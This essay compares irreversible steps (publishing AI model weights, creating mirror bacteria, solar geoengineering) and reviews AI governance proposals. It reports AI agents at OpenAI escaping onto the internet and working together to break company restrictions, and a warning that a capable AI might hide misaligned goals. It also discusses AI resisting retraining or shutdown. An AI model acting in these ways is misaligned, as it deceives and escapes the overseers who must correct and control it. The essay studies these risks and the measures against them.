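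A hosted stage is worth the delay only if the developer learns enough from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of 6 a year if its developer hosts it and 10 a year if the developer publishes it, and that publishing it has a 10% chance of causing harm of H. Over two years, publishing now is worth 20 − 0.1H, and hosting throughout is worth 12. If a year of tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, hosting it for the first year and publishing it in the second only if it is safe is worth 15.6, which is the best plan if H is above 44.

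In this example, the tests have to catch at least 53% of dangerous models for waiting to be the best plan at some level of harm. If they catch only half, the developer should publish at once if H is below 80 and never publish if it is above 80.

Developers have to test separately what a model can do without its safeguards, because ordinary customer use won't show it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI already offered to customers, and added little to what other open models could do in biology. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried. Other people can try better ones on the same weights for as long as copies exist.

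Since nobody can repair a model after publication, some researchers try to make it safer beforehand. In 2025 a team that included EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute left texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the missing material, but it could still use that information if somebody included it in a question.

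### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. But scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

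*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) considers what would happen if a mirror bacterium escaped. Its 38 authors include Esvelt, the biologist who objects to early gene-drive releases, and some scientists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria. Most of the group initially doubted that the risk was major.

Immune systems rely on molecules that fit those of invading bacteria, but many would not fit the mirror-image molecules of mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person, animal or plant they had infected. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could still feed,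 because some common nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species and evolve as they spread. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it.

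The benefits of making mirror bacteria seem small. They could produce mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down, but chemists can make these drugs in other ways. Waiting therefore gives up very little, and even a small chance of severe harm outweighs that loss. Mirror bacteria come much closer than gene drives to meeting Gardiner's conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because hardly anyone would miss the benefits lost by waiting.

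People can also learn about the danger while they wait. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is calling for experiments that would test whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria, without bringing anyone closer to building one. The centre's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence that the bacteria would evade immune systems is less certain, partly because some of the sugars that immune systems recognise already vary in handedness between species.

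Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Official bodies have mostly agreed. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). At a June 2025 meeting of nearly a hundred experts and officials at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the scientists and ethicists judged the risks significant. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium (Ireland).

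The World Health Organization warned in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that countermeasures for every affected species would probably be impossible. In its brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls for international action, such as a global forum, to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can build a mirror organism. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, but stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

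The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks restrictions on basic research are premature. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and is still years from finishing. Nobody yet knows how to assemble a self-replicating cell even from natural parts. Zhu proposes treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, and argues that there would still be time afterwards to regulate mirror organisms.

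Zhu and the scientists who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria agree on some points. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, and Zhu wants to prevent the creation of dangerous organisms. They disagree more about timing and about components such as the ribosome. Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery, while WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build one.

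The checkpoint would work only if governments noticed when somebody reached it and could then make laws faster than scientists could make mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) advises American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties early because they take so long. Two people who co-wrote the original warning say in Think Global Health that they expect mirror bacteria to become possible in 10 to 30 years. Ten years is a short time to negotiate a treaty, so waiting for the checkpoint looks risky.

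Others doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive if they escaped. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports on modelling which suggests that natural cells would outcompete them in the wild. If the modelling is right, mirror bacteria that escaped into soil or seawater might die out on their own. The modelling is less reassuring about infections, because a healthy person's blood and organs contain few ordinary bacteria to compete with the mirror bacteria.

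An outbreak might also go unnoticed at first, since existing public-health tools may not detect mirror organisms. Participants in a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) listed detection among the open technical questions. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a possible detection method, but a working test would help contain an outbreak only if people used it before the bacteria spread.

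### Solar geoengineering

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is for aircraft to spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, where they would cool the planet as large volcanic eruptions do. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. They would fall out of the air within a few years, so the operators would have to keep replacing them and could end the programme simply by grounding the aircraft.

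If solar geoengineering stopped suddenly after masking a lot of warming, the warming would return quickly, which researchers call "termination shock". A study described in MIT Technology Review's *Here's the reason we'd never halt a geoengineering project midway through* (2018) found that many areas would warm two to four times faster than they had historically. Many plants and animals could not move to new habitats in time, and rainfall could decline in the Amazon, northern Europe and Asia.

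The danger of stopping solar geoengineering depends on how much warming the particles are masking and how quickly that warming returns. As a rough example, suppose greenhouse gases warm the planet by 0.25°C a decade and the particles are masking another 1°C. If that 1°C returned over ten years, the planet would warm by 1.25°C in a decade, five times the normal rate. The rate would be less than twice the normal one if the particles were masking only 0.2°C, or if the operators took 50 years to phase out the full 1°C.

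Even an unplanned stop need not cause a shock. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, rapid warming follows if nobody restarts a large programme within a year or two. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that researchers had studied the effects of a sudden stop but given little thought to its likelihood. They think a programme could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it together and kept spare equipment. McSweeney (2018) reports in *Solar geoengineering* that Parker and Irvine concluded others had "significantly overestimated" the risk.

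Estrada (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, replies that this optimistic view leaves out the damage from rapid warming, which could trigger abrupt and irreversible changes. Estrada is mainly arguing about how bad a sudden stop would be, whereas Parker and Irvine are mainly arguing about how likely it is, so both could be right. Even on Parker and Irvine's account, there is still a risk that a severe war or pandemic could ground the fleet for years, exposing people to rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it.

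Spare aircraft also can't prevent governments from choosing to stop. Gizmodo's *Can We Make Sure Geoengineering Doesn't Backfire?* points out that several countries might suddenly abandon a programme after political change, especially if some of them blamed it for damage at home. Parker told Gizmodo that a shock would be much more likely if one country acted alone and started at high strength.

A single rich country could probably afford to start a solar geoengineering programme. But one year of spraying would mask little warming, and the commitment to continue would grow only as the programme did, so other countries would have time to object. They might find it harder to tell whether the programme was causing harm, because rainfall varies so much from year to year. Heatwaves and melting ice also do damage while countries wait, and if emissions continue, a programme that starts later has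 more warming to mask and is more dangerous to stop.

### Comparing the three

| Question | Open AI models | Mirror bacteria | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people stop it? | They can stop new releases, but can't recall copies | Yes, before anyone builds one; probably not after an escape | Yes, by grounding the aircraft |
| Can they undo the harm? | Sometimes, but the model remains available for misuse | Probably not | They can limit the warming by restarting or by phasing the programme out, but can't bring back extinct species |
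| How soon would they notice harm? | Often late, because people run copies privately | Possibly late, because existing tests may miss them | Rapid warming within a few years of a sudden stop; changes in rainfall might take much longer to attribute |
| Who could take the irreversible step alone? | Any developer of a capable model, or anyone who steals the weights | At present nobody; later perhaps one well-funded laboratory | Probably one rich country, but only by continuing for years |
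| What do people lose by waiting? | Cheaper, private and adaptable AI, and some research | Very little | Protection from some of the warming in the meantime |

Solar geoengineering is the easiest of the three to stop, but people would then have to live with the warming that followed. Schubert and Garfinkel's formula leaves out that harm, so it would make solar geoengineering look easy to reverse, as it does with electricity.

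Nobody can recall published AI models or escaped mirror bacteria, so permanence alone doesn't distinguish them. Mirror bacteria rank as more dangerous because the possible harm is much greater. Whether the permanent release of an AI model matters depends on what the model can do. Hardly anyone now worries about GPT-2, for example, which has been available since 2019.

Mirror bacteria are also the easiest of the three to stop today. The 2024 warning suggests that no one is trying to make them, and there is no industry to close down. They may be an exception to Collingridge's dilemma of control, because scientists seem to have identified the harm while it is still easy to avoid.

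The ranking also depends on what would happen without geoengineering. If countries could cut emissions fast enough to avoid dangerous warming, geoengineering would add a risk of sudden termination for little benefit. If they would keep emitting anyway, refusing geoengineering would mean accepting warming that is practically irreversible. A small programme that limited peak warming while emissions fell would be easier to end than one that let emissions continue.

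Publishing an AI model changes little if people can already download one that is just as capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the most advanced models by about three months on average. Withholding a model's weights may therefore delay public access to its abilities by only a few months, though that could be enough time to fix a security flaw the model can exploit. The benefits of publishing are also smaller when existing open models already offer most of what the new one does.

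Developers can also misuse this comparison. Suppose each new model is 5% more capable, on some scale, than the best one already public. Every developer could truthfully argue that its release made little difference, but after 20 releases the best public model would be more than two and a half times as capable as the one at the start. A regulator that compared each release only with the previous one would never find a reason to intervene.

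The case against mirror bacteria depends much less on the alternative to creating them, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without the bacteria. New evidence could weaken the case, such as experiments showing that immune systems recognise mirror bacteria well.

### Can people forget how to make something?

Governments can ban a technology more easily than they can make people forget how it works. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could still be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, although people often say this is impossible because the physics is in every university library. They argue that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by working with others and can't fully write down. If design work stopped and the last designers retired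 without training successors, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of the process.

An article in The Independent gave an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

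When the United States later began to refurbish its W76 warheads, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material inside them. The old factory was gone and few of its workers remained. Recovering the method took years and tens of millions of dollars, even though the country still had records and finished warheads to study.

But the Americans did recover it. In the 1960s, officials at the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. They didn't have to build the bomb, so the exercise shows less about the engineering skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a new nuclear state would need, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and organisations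 able to manage a huge construction project.

Nuclear disarmament is meant to be hard to reverse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes it as "unmaking" the whole system that produces nuclear weapons, including its materials, institutions and skills. Forgetting how to build the weapons can help, but it is slow, and a state that secretly kept a small design team would keep its skills while its rivals lost theirs. Uninvention is therefore best understood as a way to lengthen the warning time. If rearming took five years instead of six months, other countries would have more time to notice and respond.

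Published AI weights offer much less of this protection. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of tacit skill, but people who download the finished model don't need that skill to use it, so existing copies would still run even if the skill were lost.

Much of the knowledge needed to make mirror bacteria doesn't exist yet. Zhu's group spent years on a single protein fragment, so the work probably takes considerable skill that people won't acquire without practice. Adamala and colleagues want several difficult, expensive and slow steps to stand in the way of anyone who tries. They warn that once one group had succeeded, others could copy its methods and leave out the safeguards.

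Forgetting how to do solar geoengineering could itself be dangerous. Once a programme was masking a lot of warming, people would have to preserve the skills to run it until they had safely phased it out. A ban would not erase the idea, because people already know from volcanic eruptions that particles can cool the planet.

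## How can governments and developers keep the ability to correct course on AI?

To stop a dangerous AI system, a government has to know that the system exists, employ people who understand it, and have the legal power to act. These capacities take time to build, so *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments start building them now, while avoiding heavy regulation until they know it is needed. The strategy is "radical" because it calls for almost unlimited money, effort and political capital.

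### Preparing to regulate

The published essay makes four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

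A preview by Winter and Bullock listed a fifth, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The published essay omits it but still relies on something like it, because uncertainty alone could justify strict rules as easily as light ones. Winter and Bullock prefer light rules because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term, but that record is weak evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

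Most of the proposed measures would give governments better information. AI companies would publish their safety policies, as California and New York already require, and send more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether companies were following their own policies. Employees who told the government about a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law. California's AI law protects only employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks.

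Governments would also test advanced models themselves, so they would need to hire people who can earn far more at AI companies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its equivalent. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency.

Legal definitions should be easy to update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed such a threshold quickly, but because the bill wrote it into law, lawmakers would have had to pass another bill to change it.

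Companies also need to secure their models' weights, since a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of its grants and contracts.

They also opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad restriction on the states would probably have stayed in force for years with no federal rules in place.

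### Would a prepared government act in time?

Winter and Bullock call the burden on developers negligible. That is fair for the reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. Audits take more work, and whistleblower laws may lead to some frivolous lawsuits. But the burden is small mainly because none of these measures stops a company from training or releasing a model.

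This is also the proposal's main weakness. A regulator that learned of a dangerous model would still need the power to halt it. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a rule might require extra security once a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Someone must choose that trigger in advance, and officials must later agree that a model has met it. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits that not everyone will agree on when regulation has become a matter of national security. One reader replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

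The warning may also come late, because a company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

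There may not be years left to build institutions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, said that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027. If that forecast is right, agencies that begin hiring today will have little time to prepare.

Governments could also misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who are given new powers will start imagining problems to use them on. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that collecting information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to entrench itself.

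They illustrate the danger with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its legal position in a contract negotiation. Yet people might want a government to have such powers in a real emergency, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model.

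Denying governments emergency powers makes abuse less likely, but it also makes officials more likely to see a danger and be unable to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that would do 100 units of harm, and that a government with emergency powers would prevent it half the time. The powers then reduce expected harm by 5 units. If there is also a 5% chance that leaders will use them to do 100 units of harm, they add 5 units of expected harm and so have no net benefit.

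Winter and Bullock argue that a 5% chance of doing some good would justify the cost of a measure even if the money were otherwise wasted. This argument holds for a testing laboratory, where failure mostly wastes money, but not for powers that might do harm.

The information measures are still worth adopting, because almost any later policy would need them. Inspectors who understand AI would be as useful for enforcing a ban as for deciding that none was needed. But if a dangerous system could appear before Congress had time to pass a law, governments would also need some narrow power to stop it. Winter and Bullock don't say enough about what that power should be.

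### Letting developers go ahead

The writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, and developers would not need approval for new systems. This approach preserves the freedom to try uses that no regulator has thought of, but gives up the chance to examine a dangerous system before its release.

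Some history supports this position. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept burning dirtier fuels. They also contrast the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet with its 1992 law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules can be hard to reverse too, so a bad one may last long after people recognize it as a mistake.

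They reply that the argument works only if AI remains a fairly ordinary technology. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and very advanced AI might matter as much to national security. Collingridge's dilemma adds another difficulty, since by the time a harm is obvious, the technology may be hard to change.

Much of existing law also takes effect after the damage is done. If a firm loses money because a chatbot gave it bad tax advice, it can sue the developer and recover the loss. That gives the developer a reason to be careful, and the mistake can be repaired. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Permissionless innovation is therefore reasonable for most uses of AI, but much less so for the few systems that might do irreparable harm.

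### Banning superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar take almost the opposite position in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

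The ban on superintelligence would preserve people's ability to make later decisions without a system that might overrule them. It would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, and the pause would delay the benefits of less powerful systems. An ordinary American law cannot guarantee a permanent ban, because a later Congress could repeal it. The bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes people could still destroy it.

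The bill's definition of superintelligence is a more immediate problem. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave Lawfare a much stricter definition: a system that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. No system met that standard when he spoke in August 2026, but a prosecutor could argue that several already met the bill's. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

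Winter and Bullock recommend that an agency update the law's definition as AI changes. But people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, so the agency would be deciding what counts as a serious crime.

The ban might also leave development to other countries. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting research in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue. Kokotajlo disagrees, arguing in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first, then invite China to do the same.

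### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. They pause training, then resume it slowly under shared rules, and each country can check that the other is complying. By the mid-2030s, AI is as good as the best human professionals in nearly every field, and development stops there while researchers work out how to control anything stronger. If they don't succeed, the pause can continue.

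Companies would have to publish nearly all their AI research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this should include "everything but the model weights", which nobody could take back once they were public. Outside scientists could then look for dangers that a company or a captured regulator had missed. But people would still have to decide how to respond to those dangers, and a forum post titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures.

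Plan A preserves the option to build superintelligence later, under better conditions, but gives up the early benefits and most of America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project also considered a complete halt, called Plan S, but fears that even a well-run halt might collapse within a decade or so and start another race (*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*). Bostrom similarly worries that development might resume in a sudden jump after a long pause.

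Plan A could itself cause such a jump, because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. The plan would make this growth reversible by putting American data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and Chinese ones in Canada, and by fitting both with kill switches. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the other's new computing power, and both would return roughly to where they started.

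In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much growth in computing power could speed up an intelligence explosion. Plan A projects about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times as fast, which implies roughly six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. At either rate, governments would have very little time to respond.

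Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but here it would keep China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, because China would expect to lose its own. China would also go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to about a tenth as much. Because AI and robots could quickly rebuild the data centres, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

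The plan becomes harder to reverse every year as people grow more dependent on AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, so nearly everyone relies on what AI produces. As with electricity, the hard part of shutting the machines off would be living without them.

Davidson tentatively favours stopping data centre construction and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add computing power later if this proved unsafe, but they would be very reluctant to demolish data centres they had already built. Schubert and Garfinkel's white cloth illustrates the same asymmetry. However, AI that improves through more computing power is probably easier to understand and control, and Davidson isn't sure which route is safer overall.

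Publishing research is also irreversible. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, at which point destroying data centres would not help. Kokotajlo was open to stricter controls, but worried that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

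In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's writers put the probability that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thought that even if governments did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Going back to an earlier version

Developers can also prepare to reverse changes in a particular AI system. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023) argues that this matters more for AI than for most technologies, because an AI system can adapt to its surroundings after people start using it. Careful design prevents some harm, but designers cannot foresee every way the system will change.

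Some researchers want to give AI the capacity for moral reasoning so that it can keep its own development within limits. Van de Poel replies that nobody yet knows how to do this, and that the added complexity might produce more surprises. He would keep people in control through "meta-values", which apply to how a system changes over time and include reversibility, transparency, accountability and adaptability. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system could store copies of itself as it learned. If it began to miss tumours in younger patients, engineers could find out what had changed and restore an earlier copy.

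Van de Poel considers it unrealistic to require that every consequence of using AI be reversible. In Bergen's terms, restoring the old system would stop the technology, preventing further mistakes, but would not undo the harm to a patient whose cancer had already spread.

The method also depends on noticing the fault and having a good copy to return to. Kokotajlo warned Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Engineers might then have many stored versions and no way to tell which were safe. Van de Poel's proposal suits systems that drift by accident much better than systems that deceive people.

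He also wants to build meta-values into AI so that the system can't lose them as it changes. That makes sense for a mechanism that lets people intervene. But a mistake in a rule that nobody can change would be permanent, so people would need a way to revise the rule even if the AI could not.

### Who should be able to correct an AI?

Anthropic applies similar ideas in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document describes how Claude should think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic doesn't expect humanity to handle the arrival of powerful AI perfectly, but hopes people will be in a good position to correct mistakes. It wants to avoid irrecoverable bets while hard ethical questions remain open, and it urges extreme caution about giving AI power that people could not take back.

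Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to consider whether a possible harm could be reversed and to be especially careful before destructive actions. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI. For now, this takes priority over Claude's wider ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and nobody can yet reliably check whether a model's values are good. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic accepts that this rules out such resistance even when resisting would be right.

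The safety of an AI that accepts correction depends on the people who correct it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a company whose superintelligence obeyed it perfectly would have carried out a "power grab" over everyone else, and might be able to control the government. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, including Anthropic, among the worst possible outcomes, and tells Claude never to help with one. It also tells Claude to stop helping if someone steals it or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct.

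If a thief or a corrupt executive takes control of Claude, Anthropic wants it to refuse to help them but not to resist being retrained or shut down. They could therefore try to train the refusal out of it. Allowing Claude to resist would address this risk but create a worse one, because a model with bad values could resist for the same stated reason, and people couldn't tell the two cases apart. As long as they can't, Anthropic's choice seems right, but protection against whoever controls the model has to come from outside it.

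Winter and Bullock suggest a law barring officials from using AI that fails tests of whether it refuses illegal orders. Kokotajlo would make companies publish how they train their models, so that a court or rival company could notice if a model had been given a secret loyalty. Neither measure would stop a government that controlled the courts and ignored its own laws. That is one reason Kokotajlo wants several countries to have advanced AI, although more governments could then start a race.
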